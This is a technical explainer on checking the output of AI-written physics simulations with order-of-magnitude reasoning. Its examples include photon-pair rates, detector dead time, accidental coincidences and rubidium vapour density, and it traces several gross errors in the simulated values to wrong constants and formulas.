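*The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021) uses the population of Chile as an example. One million seems much too low and 100 million much too high, so the centre is 10 million and the half-width is one order of magnitude. An answer of 18 million, which is about right, passes because it is 0.26 orders of magnitude from the centre, while an answer of 18 billion fails because it is 3.26 away.

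A value fails the formula exactly when it lies outside the range, so a user checking a single number can compare it with the range directly. The logarithm also shows how far outside the range a value is. For example, 18 billion is 2.26 orders of magnitude above the top. The logarithm also gives equal weight to errors in both directions. On an ordinary scale, the middle of the range would be 50.5 million, and a population of 1,000 would be about as far from it as one of 101 million.

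Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the user has to check signs and zeros separately. A hard limit needs no centre or half-width, because the user only checks whether the value is beyond it.

A wide range makes the test weak. If the true value is near the bottom of the range, a prediction that is too high by almost a factor of U/L still passes. With a half-width of one order of magnitude, that factor is 100, so the test will always catch a millionfold error but will miss some errors of a factor of ten or more.

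### Combining several uncertain factors

It is often easier to give a range for each factor in a calculation than for the result. If the result is a product of independent factors, the half-widths combine roughly in quadrature, which means squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

w = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

Suppose the user knows each of four factors to within a factor of 3. Each half-width is log₁₀ 3, or 0.48, and the combined half-width is √4 × 0.48 = 0.95, which is about one order of magnitude. Adding the four half-widths directly would give 1.9, a factor of 81, but the result would be off by that much only if all four guesses were wrong by the full factor of 3 in the same direction.

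The MIT OpenCourseWare notes illustrate the benefit of splitting an estimate into factors with a deliberately crude model of guessing. Someone guesses a quantity whose true value is 10¹² and gets the exponent a third too low or too high, giving 10⁸ or 10¹⁶. If the person instead splits the quantity into 16 equal factors of 10^0.75, each guess is either 10^0.5 or 10¹. Four random trials gave products of 10^10.5, 10^13, 10^11.5 and 10^10.5. This is consistent with the quadrature rule. Each factor's exponent is off by 0.25, so the typical error in the product is √16 × 0.25 = 1 order of magnitude, compared with four for the single guess.

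Splitting an estimate into parts helps only if the user knows the parts better than the whole. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* splits Chile's population into 5 to 30 regions with half a million to 5 million people each. This moves the centre of the estimate to 19 million and shrinks the half-width from 1 to 0.63 orders of magnitude. If the combined half-width had been larger than 1, keeping the original range would have been better.

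The rule has limits. If the same uncertain efficiency applies to two detectors, it enters the product twice and its half-width doubles, because both errors go in the same direction. A small error in a factor inside an exponential, such as temperature in a vapour density, can cause a large error in the result. *Explicit tracking of uncertainty increases the power of quantitative rule-of-thumb reasoning* (2014) also warns that the standard formulas can misrepresent the result when the distributions are not bell-shaped. In such cases, a short program can draw thousands of sets of random values from the ranges, run the calculation on each set and show the spread of the results.

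### Tracing a failure

*1.5 Estimates and Fermi Calculations*, a physics textbook page from XYZ Homework, recommends checking the units of an absurd estimate first, then the arithmetic and then the reasoning. Computers seldom get arithmetic wrong, so an error in AI-written code is probably in the units, constants or formulas.

To find the source of a discrepancy, the user works from the inputs towards the result. The first value that is outside its expected range, or inconsistent with earlier values, shows which step to examine. Every value calculated from it is also suspect, so rescaling only the final result is not enough. A discrepancy of almost exactly 1,000 times suggests milliwatts in place of watts, and one of about 6.3 times suggests a missing factor of 2π. After correcting the step, the user should run the program again and repeat all the checks, since one error can hide another.

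### A first example: the Michelson interferometer

Most of the numbers in Rithvik's Michelson simulation follow from three settings in the design: a laser power of 5 milliwatts, a wavelength of 632.8 nanometres and a mirror travel of 100 micrometres. A user could therefore set ranges for those numbers without seeing any output. The ranges in this table are illustrative and fairly loose.

| Quantity | Expected range | Half-width | Simulated value | Distance from centre | Result |
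|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photons per second | 8 × 10¹⁵ to 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 1.59 × 10¹⁶ | 0.00 | Pass |
| Mirror movement per fringe | 250 to 400 nm | 0.10 | 316.33 nm | 0.00 | Pass |
| Fringes over 100 micrometres | 200 to 500 | 0.20 | 10 | 1.50 | Fail |
| Fringe contrast | 0.5 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.839 | 0.07 | Pass |
| Fringe visibility | 0.5 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.0192 | 1.57 | Fail |

The photon flux passes the check, since 0.005 watts divided by a photon energy of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules gives 1.59 × 10¹⁶ photons per second. If the program had treated the 5 milliwatts as 5 watts, the flux would have been 1,000 times higher and clearly failed.

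The fringe spacing is also right. Light travels to the mirror and back, so moving the mirror by half a wavelength (316.4 nanometres) lengthens the path by a whole wavelength and produces one fringe.

The fringe count is the first value to fail, at 10 instead of about 316. The spacing is correct and the design gives the right travel, so the fault must lie in how the program scanned the mirror or counted the fringes. The scan may have been too short, or the program may have calculated the brightness at too few positions. A curve with fewer than two points per fringe shows a false, slower pattern. For example, 316 fringes sampled at 306 evenly spaced positions would look like about 10. Printing the start, end and number of positions would show whether either explanation is right.

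Visibility is the difference between the brightest and darkest intensities divided by their sum. At a visibility of 0.0192, the bright fringes would be only 4% brighter than the dark ones, whereas at 0.839 they would be about 11 times as bright. Some people define contrast as the difference divided by the brightest intensity, but a contrast of 0.839 still means a visibility of 0.72, so neither definition explains the gap between the two numbers. Two nearly equal beams should give a visibility close to 1, so 0.0192 is the worse of the two values. The next step is to print the two intensities used to calculate it.

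The simulation also has an error that none of these comparisons can reveal. Rithvik notes that the bright and dark fringes are swapped, with more light at a quarter-wave path difference than at zero. Swapping them doesn't change any magnitude, including the largest and smallest intensities, the fringe spacing and the number of fringes.

Testing a special case with a known answer catches this error. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists both this test and order-of-magnitude analysis among six strategies that physicists use to make sense of an equation. Here the special case is an interferometer with arms of equal length. Each beam reflects once from the beam splitter and passes through it once on its way to the screen, so with an ideal symmetric beam splitter the beams arrive in phase and the screen should be bright.

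### What a pass or a fail is worth

How much a check's result should change the user's mind depends on how common gross errors are. Suppose that 10% of the values in AI-written calculations are grossly wrong, and that the check catches 90% of these but also fails 5% of the correct values. These percentages are made up because nobody has measured the real ones.

Out of 1,000 values, 100 are grossly wrong, and the check fails 90 of them and passes 10. Of the 900 correct values, it fails 45 and passes 855. So 10 of the 865 values that pass are wrong, or about 1.2%, and 90 of the 135 that fail are wrong, or about 67%. This is Bayes' theorem worked out with whole numbers. The table repeats the calculation for other starting error rates.

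| Grossly wrong before the check | Still wrong after a pass | Really wrong after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 89% |

If gross errors are rare, most failures are false alarms, and the user should suspect the range as well as the model. Even when 10% of predictions have gross errors, a third of the failures are false alarms, so the user should trace a value that falls outside a typical range before rejecting it. By contrast, correct values almost never exceed a hard limit. If the false alarm rate in the example fell from 5% to 0.1%, a failure would mean a 99% chance of a gross error.

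A simulation can still contain a gross error after one of its numbers passes the check. If 20 values have each passed but still have a 1.2% chance of being grossly wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is grossly wrong is about 21%.

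## Checking photon pair rates and detector counts

The figure of 2.7 billion counts per detector is the last in a series of numbers that starts with the laser's power. In Anubuddhi's hyperentangled source, a 300-milliwatt laser at 405 nanometres feeds two crystals of beta-barium borate (BBO), a common material for SPDC, each 2 mm long. The photon pairs pass through optics that shape and sort the light, then reach four SPADs. Rithvik reports that the simulation gave 6.11 × 10¹⁰ pairs per second.

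The numbers must fall at each step from pump photons to generated, collected and detected pairs, and the number of coincidences cannot exceed the number of counts at either detector. A user can check this order in seconds, but finding which number is wrong takes a little arithmetic.

### From laser power to pair rate

At 4.91 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per photon, a laser of 0.3 watts emits about 6.11 × 10¹⁷ photons per second. The simulated pair rate is exactly a ten-millionth of that:

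6.11 × 10¹⁷ × 10⁻⁷ = 6.11 × 10¹⁰ pairs per second

The match to three digits suggests that the program scaled the number of pump photons by a conversion efficiency of 10⁻⁷, contrary to Rithvik's suggestion that it didn't scale the number properly. It is still unclear whether 10⁻⁷ was the right efficiency.

The simulated pairs carry 6.11 × 10¹⁰ × 4.91 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per second, or 30 nanowatts, which is a tiny part of the 300 milliwatts going in. The simulated rate is therefore consistent with conservation of energy but could still be wrong, so the user needs a measured efficiency to check it.

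Rithvik's paper is a poor source for the efficiency value. It lists an efficiency of 10⁻⁷ for this source but gives an expected rate of 10⁴ to 10⁶ pairs per second in each crystal. Half of the pump light goes to each crystal, so an efficiency of 10⁻⁷ would give 3 × 10¹⁰ pairs per second per crystal, while the expected rate corresponds to an efficiency between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 3 × 10⁻¹². The paper also contradicts itself on whether 10⁻⁷ is normal for BBO or a thousand times too high, and a reader who took it as normal would have accepted the absurd rate as correct.

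### Which pairs the efficiency counts

Specifying which pairs each efficiency includes removes much of the confusion. The figure of 10⁻⁸ per millimetre that Ling and colleagues cite covers pairs leaving the crystal in every direction. For 2 mm of crystal and a 300-milliwatt laser, it gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ pairs per second. The simulated rate is only five times higher, which is not a gross error for a count of pairs in all directions.

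An experiment can use only the pairs that travel towards its detectors, which are a small fraction of those the crystal produces. *High efficiency entangled photon pair collection in type II parametric fluorescence* describes collecting pairs from a 2 mm BBO crystal into two single-mode fibres, which accept light from a very narrow range of directions. At low power the detectors recorded 900 coincidences per second for each milliwatt of pump light. The coincidence rate was 28.6% of the count rate at one detector.

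If a photon travelling towards a fibre has a 28.6% chance of being counted, the chance of counting both photons in a pair is 0.286², or 8.2%. Dividing 900 coincidences per second per milliwatt by 0.082 gives about 11,000 pairs per second per milliwatt that travel towards the fibres. At 300 milliwatts, there would be 270,000 coincidences and 3.3 million pairs per second. The simulated pair rate is about 18,000 times higher.

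A second source gives a similar answer. *When More Light Means Less Quantum* (Mironowicz and Bourennane, 2025) describes a pulsed laser used in tests of entanglement. It emits 80 million pulses per second with about 10¹⁰ photons per pulse, and each pump photon has a chance of around 10⁻¹² of producing an entangled pair. The laser therefore emits 8 × 10¹⁷ photons per second, slightly more than Anubuddhi's, and produces roughly 800,000 usable pairs per second.

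An efficiency of 10⁻⁷ is about five times too high for all the pairs that a 2 mm BBO crystal generates, and 10,000 to 100,000 times too high for the pairs that reach the collecting optics, so "a thousand times too high" is wrong in both cases. Rithvik's expected rate of 10⁴ to 10⁶ pairs per second makes sense only for collected or detected pairs.

According to Ling and colleagues, the total pair rate doesn't depend on the width of the pump beam, but the rate into a matched pair of narrow beams is inversely proportional to the pump beam's area. Halving the width of all the beams would roughly quadruple the collected rate without producing more pairs overall. A program that calculates a collected rate therefore needs beam widths, and one that uses only power, wavelength and a fixed efficiency leaves out the effect of focusing.

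*Optimal focusing for maximal collection of entangled narrow-band photon pairs* describes a source that produces pairs with one photon at 810 nanometres and the other at 1,550. The crystal generated an estimated 8.6 million pairs per second before the photons entered the fibres. The table multiplies that rate by the reported losses to show how the pair rate and detector counts should fit together.

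| Quantity | Enters the fibre | Passes the filter | Calculated rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photons at 810 nm | 32% | 85% | 2.34 million/s | 2.3 million/s |
| Photons at 1,550 nm | 79% | 35% | 2.38 million/s | 2.4 million/s |
| Both photons of a pair | 11% | 30% (0.85 × 0.35) | 281,000/s | 274,000/s |

Some of the percentages probably come from the same counts, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm the 8.6 million. But a simulation's output should be at least this consistent. The table also shows that even a carefully aligned source can lose 30 of every 31 pairs before the light reaches a detector.

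### Working back from the counts

Laboratories seldom measure the pair rate directly. They infer it from the counts. Suppose R pairs per second set off towards two detectors, and the detectors register fractions η₁ and η₂ of their photons after all losses. The count rates S₁ and S₂ and the coincidence rate C are then:

S₁ = η₁R, S₂ = η₂R, C = η₁η₂R

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives R = S₁S₂/C. The efficiencies cancel, so you don't need to know them. In some experiments both photons leave in the same beam, and an ordinary beam splitter separates them only half of the time. This halves the coincidence rate, so R = S₁S₂/(2C).

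*Generation of UV-Vis correlated photon pairs using PP-LaBGeO5* (2025) reports detector counts of 77,700 and 84,500 per second per milliwatt for such a source, with 2,250 coincidences per second per milliwatt. From these, the formula gives 1.46 million pairs per second per milliwatt, close to the paper's figure of 1.45 million. Mistaking the coincidence rate for the pair rate would give an answer about 640 times too low.

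The same division is a useful internal check on a simulation that prints all four values. However, the formula leaves out any pair whose photons both miss the optics, because they add nothing to any of the counts. A bulk crystal emits over a range of directions, so R is lower than the total generated rate.

### Measured rates for different sources

The type of source changes the pair rate far more than the laser power does. In a bulk crystal, the pump beam and the pairs travel freely. A periodically poled crystal's internal orientation reverses at regular intervals, which lets the pairs produced along its whole length add up. A waveguide is a narrow channel that keeps the light concentrated as it travels. The narrowest ones here, in thin films of lithium niobate, are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide.

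The table gives rates per second per milliwatt of pump light. Besides the BBO and LaBGeO₅ sources, it includes a bulk crystal of periodically poled potassium titanyl phosphate (PPKTP) from *Polarization-entangled photon-pair source obtained via type-II non-collinear SPDC process with PPKTP crystal* (2015) and a PPKTP waveguide from Schneeloch and colleagues. It also includes a lithium niobate waveguide from *Highly efficient visible and near-IR photon pair generation with thin-film lithium niobate* (2023), which Harper, Hwang and colleagues pumped at almost the same wavelength as the pump in Anubuddhi's source.

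| Source | All pairs generated | Pairs sent towards the detectors, before losses | Detected coincidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBO crystal, 2 mm | About 4 × 10⁷ (estimate) | About 11,000 | 900 |
| PPKTP crystal | – | At least 41,000 | 2,000 to 2,200 for each of two polarisation settings |
| Periodically poled LaBGeO₅ | – | 1.45 × 10⁶ | 2,250 |
| PPKTP waveguide | 6.5 × 10⁷ | Same, since all pairs follow the channel | – |
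| Thin-film lithium niobate waveguide | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | Same | – |

The detected rates for the three crystals lie within a factor of five of each other, including both polarisation settings for PPKTP. The other columns span many orders of magnitude, partly because the devices differ and partly because the columns list different quantities. Crystal length has a much smaller effect. The 2015 paper estimates that a 25 mm PPKTP crystal would produce about four times as many pairs per nanometre of bandwidth as the one it tested.

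The last row changes the verdict on Anubuddhi's pair rate. Harper and colleagues measured 1.1 pairs for every 10,000 pump photons, an efficiency a thousand times higher than the disputed 10⁻⁷. At that efficiency, 0.27 milliwatts inside the waveguide would produce 6.11 × 10¹⁰ pairs per second. About 90% of their laser light did not enter the waveguide, so the laser would need to supply about 2.8 milliwatts. The BBO source would need more than 5 kilowatts to send the same number of pairs towards the detectors.

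The 0.27 milliwatt figure is an extrapolation, because Harper and colleagues measured at much lower power. Their example raw data come from a run at 45 nanowatts, which would have produced about a million pairs per second. The pair rate was proportional to power over the range they tested, and their theoretical estimate of 2.66 × 10¹¹ pairs per second per milliwatt agrees with the measurement.

A typical range can therefore go out of date. Harper and colleagues write that SPDC needs more than a million pump photons per pair even in the best crystals, but their own chip needs fewer than 10,000. An AI-written design that specifies a thin-film waveguide may predict a rate that looks absurdly high to someone who has worked only with bulk crystals. The BBO design uses a bulk crystal, so the higher efficiency of waveguides doesn't justify its predicted rate.

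Papers on bright sources often divide the pair rate by the bandwidth as well as the power, which makes the numbers harder to compare. *A ultrabright, two-colour photon pair source based on thin-film lithium niobate* (Babel, Bollmers and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.4 million pairs per second per milliwatt per gigahertz for a waveguide that makes pairs at 815 and 1,550 nanometres. Harper and colleagues report 1.6 billion pairs per second per milliwatt per nanometre. At 811 nanometres, one nanometre corresponds to about 456 gigahertz, so their figure is equal to 3.5 million pairs per second per milliwatt per gigahertz. The two chips are about equally bright by this measure, although the published numbers differ by a factor of 360.

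### How many photons a detector can count

A better crystal could make the pair rate possible, but it could not rescue the detector counts. Let n be the number of photons per second that a detector would count if it had no dead time, m the number it really counts, and τ the dead time. In each second the detector is dead for mτ seconds. It is ready for the remaining fraction, 1 − mτ, and counts only that fraction of the n photons:

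m = n(1 − mτ), so m = n/(1 + nτ)

As n grows, m gets closer and closer to 1/τ, which is 20 million per second for these SPADs, but never reaches it.

Some detectors behave worse in bright light, because a photon that arrives during the dead time restarts it. Such a detector counts a photon only if no other photon arrived in the preceding interval τ. When photons arrive at random, an average of nτ of them arrive in that interval, and the chance of none is exp(−nτ). This gives a second formula:

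m = n·exp(−nτ)

For a dead time of 50 nanoseconds, the count rate now peaks at 1/(eτ), or 7.4 million per second, when n is 20 million per second. The table compares the two formulas at this dead time.

| Photons per second that would register without dead time | Counted, if late photons have no effect | Counted, if late photons restart the dead time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99,500 | 99,500 |
| 1 million | 952,000 | 951,000 |
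| 10 million | 6.7 million | 6.1 million |
| 20 million | 10 million | 7.4 million |
| 100 million | 16.7 million | 674,000 |
| 2.7 billion | 19.9 million | 0 |

The choice of formula hardly matters up to a million counts per second. At 2.7 billion, one detector would read just below its limit and the other would read nothing, so a low count in a real experiment can mean that too much light is reaching the detector.

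Solving the first formula for n, the photon rate needed to produce a given count rate m, gives n = m/(1 − mτ). For m = 2.7 billion counts per second and a dead time of 50 nanoseconds, mτ is 135 and n is about −20 million photons per second. A negative photon rate is impossible, so no amount of light could produce that count rate. In general, a predicted count rate multiplied by the dead time must be below 1.

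The simulated count is 4.4% of the pair rate of 6.11 × 10¹⁰. In the design, the devices that sort the light pass 85% of the photons and the detectors register 70%, so the probability of detecting both photons of a pair is (0.85 × 0.70)², or 35%. Dividing that by eight gives 4.4%. The program therefore seems to have multiplied the pair rate by fixed fractions and left out dead time. With a realistic 3.3 million pairs per second, the same 4.4% would give about 146,000 counts per second, and dead time would remove less than 1% of them. Replacing one constant would have made both the pair rate and the count realistic.

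The limit depends on the detector. Rithvik gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ counts per second as the usual maximum for SPADs, somewhat below the 20 million implied by the dead time. A superconducting nanowire detector uses a very thin cold wire that briefly loses its superconductivity when it absorbs a photon. Many of these recover within tens of nanoseconds, so a single wire can count tens of millions of photons per second, and the fastest can count more. An array can count faster still because some of its wires are ready while others recover, so N independent wires have a combined limit of N/τ. In 2023, a team at Caltech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported an array of 32 nanowires that counted about 1.5 billion photons per second. Anubuddhi's prediction is higher than that for each of four ordinary SPADs.

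Real count rates also stop rising in proportion to laser power before they reach their limit. *High brightness single mode source of correlated photon pairs*, which describes an optical-fibre source, attributes its discrepancies at high power to saturation in both the detectors and the coincidence electronics. A simulation whose counts rise linearly with laser power up to tens of millions per second has probably left out saturation.

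Such a shortfall can also have causes other than dead time. The BBO source reached 360,800 coincidences per second at 465 milliwatts, but at 900 per milliwatt it would have reached 418,500. Dead time in two separate detectors should reduce coincidences more than single counts, because a coincidence requires both detectors to be ready at once. But the paper reports the same ratio of coincidences to single counts, 0.286, over the whole range of power. This suggests that something else caused most of the loss, perhaps in the laser or the crystal.

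### Accidental coincidences

Coincidences allow another check that requires no literature. The counter in the hyperentangled design treats detections within 500 picoseconds of each other as simultaneous. At the simulated pair rate, the average number of pairs in one such window is:

6.11 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 31

The counter cannot distinguish which of 31 overlapping pairs a photon belongs to. If pairs arrive at random, the chance that a window contains exactly one pair is less than two in a trillion. Yet the simulation produced perfect correlations, with a visibility of 1.000 and a CHSH value of 2.828, the maximum quantum mechanics allows.

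An accidental coincidence occurs when photons from different pairs, or other unrelated detections, fall in the same window. Detector 1 fires S₁ times per second, and each time an average of S₂τ_c unrelated counts from detector 2 fall within the window τ_c. The accidental rate A is therefore:

A = S₁S₂τ_c

The BBO experiment used this formula with a small correction for photons that belong to true pairs. In one set of measurements, each detector recorded about 420,000 counts per second and the overall efficiency was 21.4%, which implies about 90,000 true coincidences per second. With a one-nanosecond window, the corrected formula gives about 140 accidental coincidences per second, which would be negligible.

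For the hyperentangled source, the uncorrected formula gives (2.7 × 10⁹)² × 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 3.6 billion accidental coincidences per second. This is impossible because each detector registers only 2.7 billion counts per second. The formula holds only when S₁τ_c and S₂τ_c are both well below 1, and here they are 1.35. A result like this shows that the inputs are far outside the range where the experiment could work.

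The effect on the visibility is easy to estimate. True coincidences are proportional to the pair rate R, and accidental ones to R². If each side measures polarisation and background light is negligible, the visibility of a perfect entangled state falls to about:

V = 1/(1 + Rτ_c)

Detector efficiency cancels out of this formula. With 31 pairs per window, V is about 0.03, and the CHSH value would be about 0.09 instead of 2.828. A CHSH value above 2 requires V above 0.71, which means fewer than about 0.4 pairs per window. With a 500-picosecond window, the limit for this kind of measurement is roughly 800 million pairs per second, however good the crystal is.

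Rithvik also objects to the perfect visibility, but on the grounds that losses in the sorters and detectors should reduce it to about 0.60. The real problem with the simulated result is overlapping pairs. Lost photons reduce the number of coincidences, but they don't by themselves weaken the correlations between the remaining pairs. The BBO experiment had an overall efficiency of only 21.4% for its polarisation measurements and still reached a CHSH value of magnitude 2.70.

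### Several pairs at once

In a pulsed experiment, a whole pulse plays the role of the window. If a pulse produces λ pairs on average and pairs appear independently, the probabilities follow the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ)/k!

Two pairs are then λ/2 times as likely as one. When all the light is in a single mode, meaning one definite shape in space and time, the pairs tend to bunch together and the ratio is closer to λ. This factor of two matters for a precise design but not for an order-of-magnitude check. Schneeloch and colleagues derive the statistics and examine how a higher pair rate makes it harder to obtain exactly one photon at a time.

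Mironowicz and Bourennane show the effect in experimental data. As the average rose from 0.0036 to 0.065 pairs per pulse, coincidences rose from 4,000 to 70,000 per second and the measured CHSH value fell from 2.76 to 2.65. Their model predicts a drop to 2 at about 0.75 pairs per pulse, while the simpler formula above gives 0.4 for a perfect state. The estimates differ by a factor of two, partly because they fitted their model to the measurements. Both are far below 31 pairs per pulse.

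At ordinary laser power, a BBO crystal is far from having this problem. *Phase matching in β-barium borate crystals for spontaneous parametric down-conversion* (2018) used a 100-milliwatt laser at 405 nanometres and a 2 mm crystal, the same values as in Anubuddhi's Hong-Ou-Mandel design. The paper describes the chance of producing four photons together as negligible compared with that of producing two.

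Anubuddhi's Franson simulation passes the same test. At 1.02 million pairs per second, a 2-nanosecond window contains 0.002 pairs on average. Each detector registers half of the photons that reach it, so it could count at most about half a million per second from these pairs. The highest simulated coincidence rate, 217,000 per second, is below that, so its order of magnitude is right too. The rate may still be about four times too high, because each interferometer has two exits but only one detector, and the simulation does not account for the photons that take the other exit.

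### The GHZ rate

The simulated GHZ source produced 1.37 × 10¹¹ triple coincidences per second, a rate that its own inputs rule out. Two separate 150-milliwatt lasers at 405 nanometres each emit 3.06 × 10¹⁷ photons per second. With the program's efficiency of 10⁻⁷, each crystal produces 3.06 × 10¹⁰ pairs per second. Each triple coincidence uses a pair from both crystals, so there can be at most 3.06 × 10¹⁰ triple coincidences per second, less than a quarter of the predicted rate.

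The formula for accidental coincidences explains where the number probably came from. The design has a window of one nanosecond and three detectors with an efficiency of 70%, and the program gave a probability of 0.428 for the step that joins the two pairs. Together these reproduce the result:

(3.06 × 10¹⁰)² × 10⁻⁹ × 0.70³ × 0.428 = 1.37 × 10¹¹

This formula is a reasonable way to estimate how often two independent sources fire within the same nanosecond, as long as a window seldom contains a pair from either source. Here a window contains an average of 31 pairs from each source, so the program seems to have applied the formula far outside its valid range.

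The formula squares the pair rate, so it also squares any error in the efficiency. With the measured BBO rate of 11,000 pairs per milliwatt, each crystal would send 1.65 million pairs per second towards the detectors. The same calculation gives about 400 triple coincidences per second, within Rithvik's expected range of 1 to 1,000. The simulated pair rate was about 18,500 times too high, which made the triple rate about 340 million times too high. The wrong efficiency constant can account for the largest errors in both the hyperentangled and the GHZ simulations.

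Even 400 per second would be too optimistic for the entangled state. Two photons interfere properly only if they overlap in time, and photons behind a 3-nanometre filter last about 0.73 picoseconds, according to Anubuddhi's Hong-Ou-Mandel simulation. The one-nanosecond window is about 1,400 times longer. Because the lasers run continuously and the pairs appear at random times, most photons that arrive in the same window would not overlap, and the useful rate would be less than one per second.

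The GHZ simulation also reported a signal-to-noise ratio of 10³², which Rithvik calls meaningless. It probably made a mistake with units. Each detector has 100 dark counts (counts without a photon) per second, so the chance of a dark count in a given nanosecond is 10⁻⁷, and the chance of one in all three detectors is 10⁻²¹. Dividing a rate of 1.37 × 10¹¹ per second by this probability gives 1.37 × 10³² per second, which cannot be a signal-to-noise ratio because it still has units.

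Published multi-photon rates are far lower. *High brightness single mode source of correlated photon pairs* predicts more than 80,000 detected pairs and more than 80 four-photon events per second from its fibre source, and describes the four-photon rate as two orders of magnitude above any earlier experiment. The two rates are consistent. If the laser emits 80 million pulses per second, a detected pair appears in one pulse in 1,000. Two detected pairs should then appear in about one pulse in a million, or 80 times per second. Later sources are brighter, but a pulsed experiment cannot record more four-photon events per second than the laser emits pulses.

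A stronger laser raises these rates but also produces more unwanted extra pairs. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Krenn and Gu (2026) point out in *Automated experimental design for high-probability entanglement generation* that calculations usually ignore these extra pairs. When they included them for a four-photon GHZ source, a stronger pump made successful detections more frequent but lowered the fidelity of the state. Some of their other designs use interference to suppress the extra pairs, which reduces the trade-off between rate and fidelity but doesn't eliminate it.

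*Bottom-Up Design of Quantum Optical Experiments Using Discrete Generative Models* (Huidobro-Meezs, Paiva-Ortega and Vargas-Hernández, 2026) derives such a relation for two families of six-photon experiments. The detected rate is proportional to (1 − F)/F², where F is the fidelity, so raising the fidelity from 99% to 99.9% cuts the rate about tenfold. The exact formula applies only to those designs. But if the fidelity in a simulation of a multi-photon source doesn't change as the laser power rises, the program has probably left out the extra pairs.

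## Checking vapour density and optical depth

Few people know offhand how many atoms a warm glass cell contains, so a wrong vapour density is easier to miss than an impossible detector count. Anubuddhi's design for electromagnetically induced transparency (EIT) has 18 components, including a 75 mm rubidium-87 cell at 50 °C, a 0.5 mW probe laser at 795 nm and the second laser that EIT requires, a 50 mW coupling laser at 780 nm. The simulated gas in Rithvik's paper had only 16,030 atoms per cubic centimetre. Its optical depth was therefore 0.00035, and it transmitted 99.97% of the probe light whether the coupling laser was on or off.

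Checking the density takes one formula and a pocket calculator. Correcting it then exposes other errors that the low density had hidden.

### Vapour pressure

A vapour cell contains a little rubidium metal. Atoms evaporate from the metal and condense back onto it, and the gas settles at the pressure where the two rates are equal, called the vapour pressure. As long as some metal remains, the vapour pressure depends on the temperature but not on the size of the cell. Achar, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Direct determination of atomic number density in MEMS vapor cells*, found the same densities in cells 2 mm and 100 mm long.

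A rubidium atom needs about 0.80 electronvolts to break away from its neighbours and leave the metal. The typical thermal energy at 50 °C is only 0.028 electronvolts. This is kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.381 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. The share of atoms that can escape is roughly exp(−0.80/0.028), or exp(−29). Because the exponent is large, a small change in temperature changes this share noticeably. Warming the cell from 50 to 60 °C raises the absolute temperature by only 3% but more than doubles the density.

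### Calculating the density

For liquid rubidium, Steck (2001), in *Rubidium 87 D Line Data*, gives the formula:

log₁₀ P = 7.193 − 4040/T

P is the vapour pressure in torr, a unit equal to 1/760 of atmospheric pressure. The constant 7.193 is the sum of 4.312, which gives the pressure in atmospheres, and 2.881, which converts atmospheres to torr. The ideal gas law then gives the number of atoms per unit volume, with the pressure in pascals:

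n = P/(kT)

For a cell at 50 °C, the calculation has five steps:

1. The temperature is 50 + 273.15 = 323.15 kelvin.
2. The logarithm is 7.193 − 12.502 = −5.309, so the pressure is 4.91 × 10⁻⁶ torr.
3. One torr is 133.3 pascals, so the pressure is 6.55 × 10⁻⁴ pascals.
4. Dividing by kT gives 1.47 × 10¹⁷ atoms per cubic metre.
5. Dividing by a million gives 1.47 × 10¹¹ atoms per cubic centimetre.

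The simulated density of 16,030 is about 9.2 million times lower. If a user had set an expected range of 5 × 10¹⁰ to 5 × 10¹¹, the simulated value would be 7.0 orders of magnitude below the centre of the range, which extends only 0.5 orders of magnitude to either side.

A rule of thumb also gives a rough density without a formula. Rubidium vapour has about 10¹⁰ atoms per cubic centimetre at room temperature, and the density doubles roughly every 8 °C. A cell at 50 °C is about 25 °C warmer than the room, enough for three doublings, so its density should be around 10¹¹ atoms per cubic centimetre.

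Rithvik gives the size of the error as 10⁶ in the results section and 10⁷ in the discussion, and the second figure is closer.

### Errors in the temperature or the formula

The formula has a stated accuracy of 5% between 25 and 277 °C. Achar and colleagues tested it by measuring how much laser light rubidium vapour absorbed at temperatures from 20 to 90 °C. The densities they inferred matched the formula within the experimental uncertainty, and two wavelengths gave the same result.

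Older formulas give somewhat lower values. *Absolute absorption on the rubidium D lines* (Siddons, Adams and colleagues, 2008) uses one from a 1963 reference book, and Steck describes that formula as probably less accurate. The table compares the two formulas.

| Temperature | Atoms per cm³, formula in Steck | Atoms per cm³, older formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| 40 °C | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ |
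| 50 °C | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 60 °C | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 80 °C | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹² |

The formulas differ by 30 to 40%, which matters for a precise measurement but not for this check. The older formula is still common in the EIT literature. *Stored light and EIT at high optical depths* (2008) gives densities of 3.8 × 10¹⁰ to 1.1 × 10¹² for 39 to 79 °C, exactly what the older formula predicts. *Slow and stored light and optical depth* (2008) gives nearly the same range for 40 to 80 °C.

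A wrong temperature reading cannot explain the gap either. If the cell were at 40 °C, the density would be 2.4 times lower. To bring it down to 16,030, the cell would have to be at about −64 °C, if the formula for solid rubidium holds that far below its tested range. Real temperature errors are much smaller. Achar and colleagues warn that a heater's controller does not show the temperature of the glass. Even with four sensors on the cell, they found differences of 1 to 2 °C across it when it was hot. An error of 2 °C changes the density by about 19%.

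The isotopic composition of a cell can affect the reference density more than its temperature does. Only 27.8% of natural rubidium is rubidium-87, so a cell of natural rubidium at 50 °C has about 4 × 10¹⁰ atoms of that isotope per cubic centimetre. Anubuddhi's design specifies a rubidium-87 cell, so the right reference value is the full 1.47 × 10¹¹ atoms per cubic centimetre.

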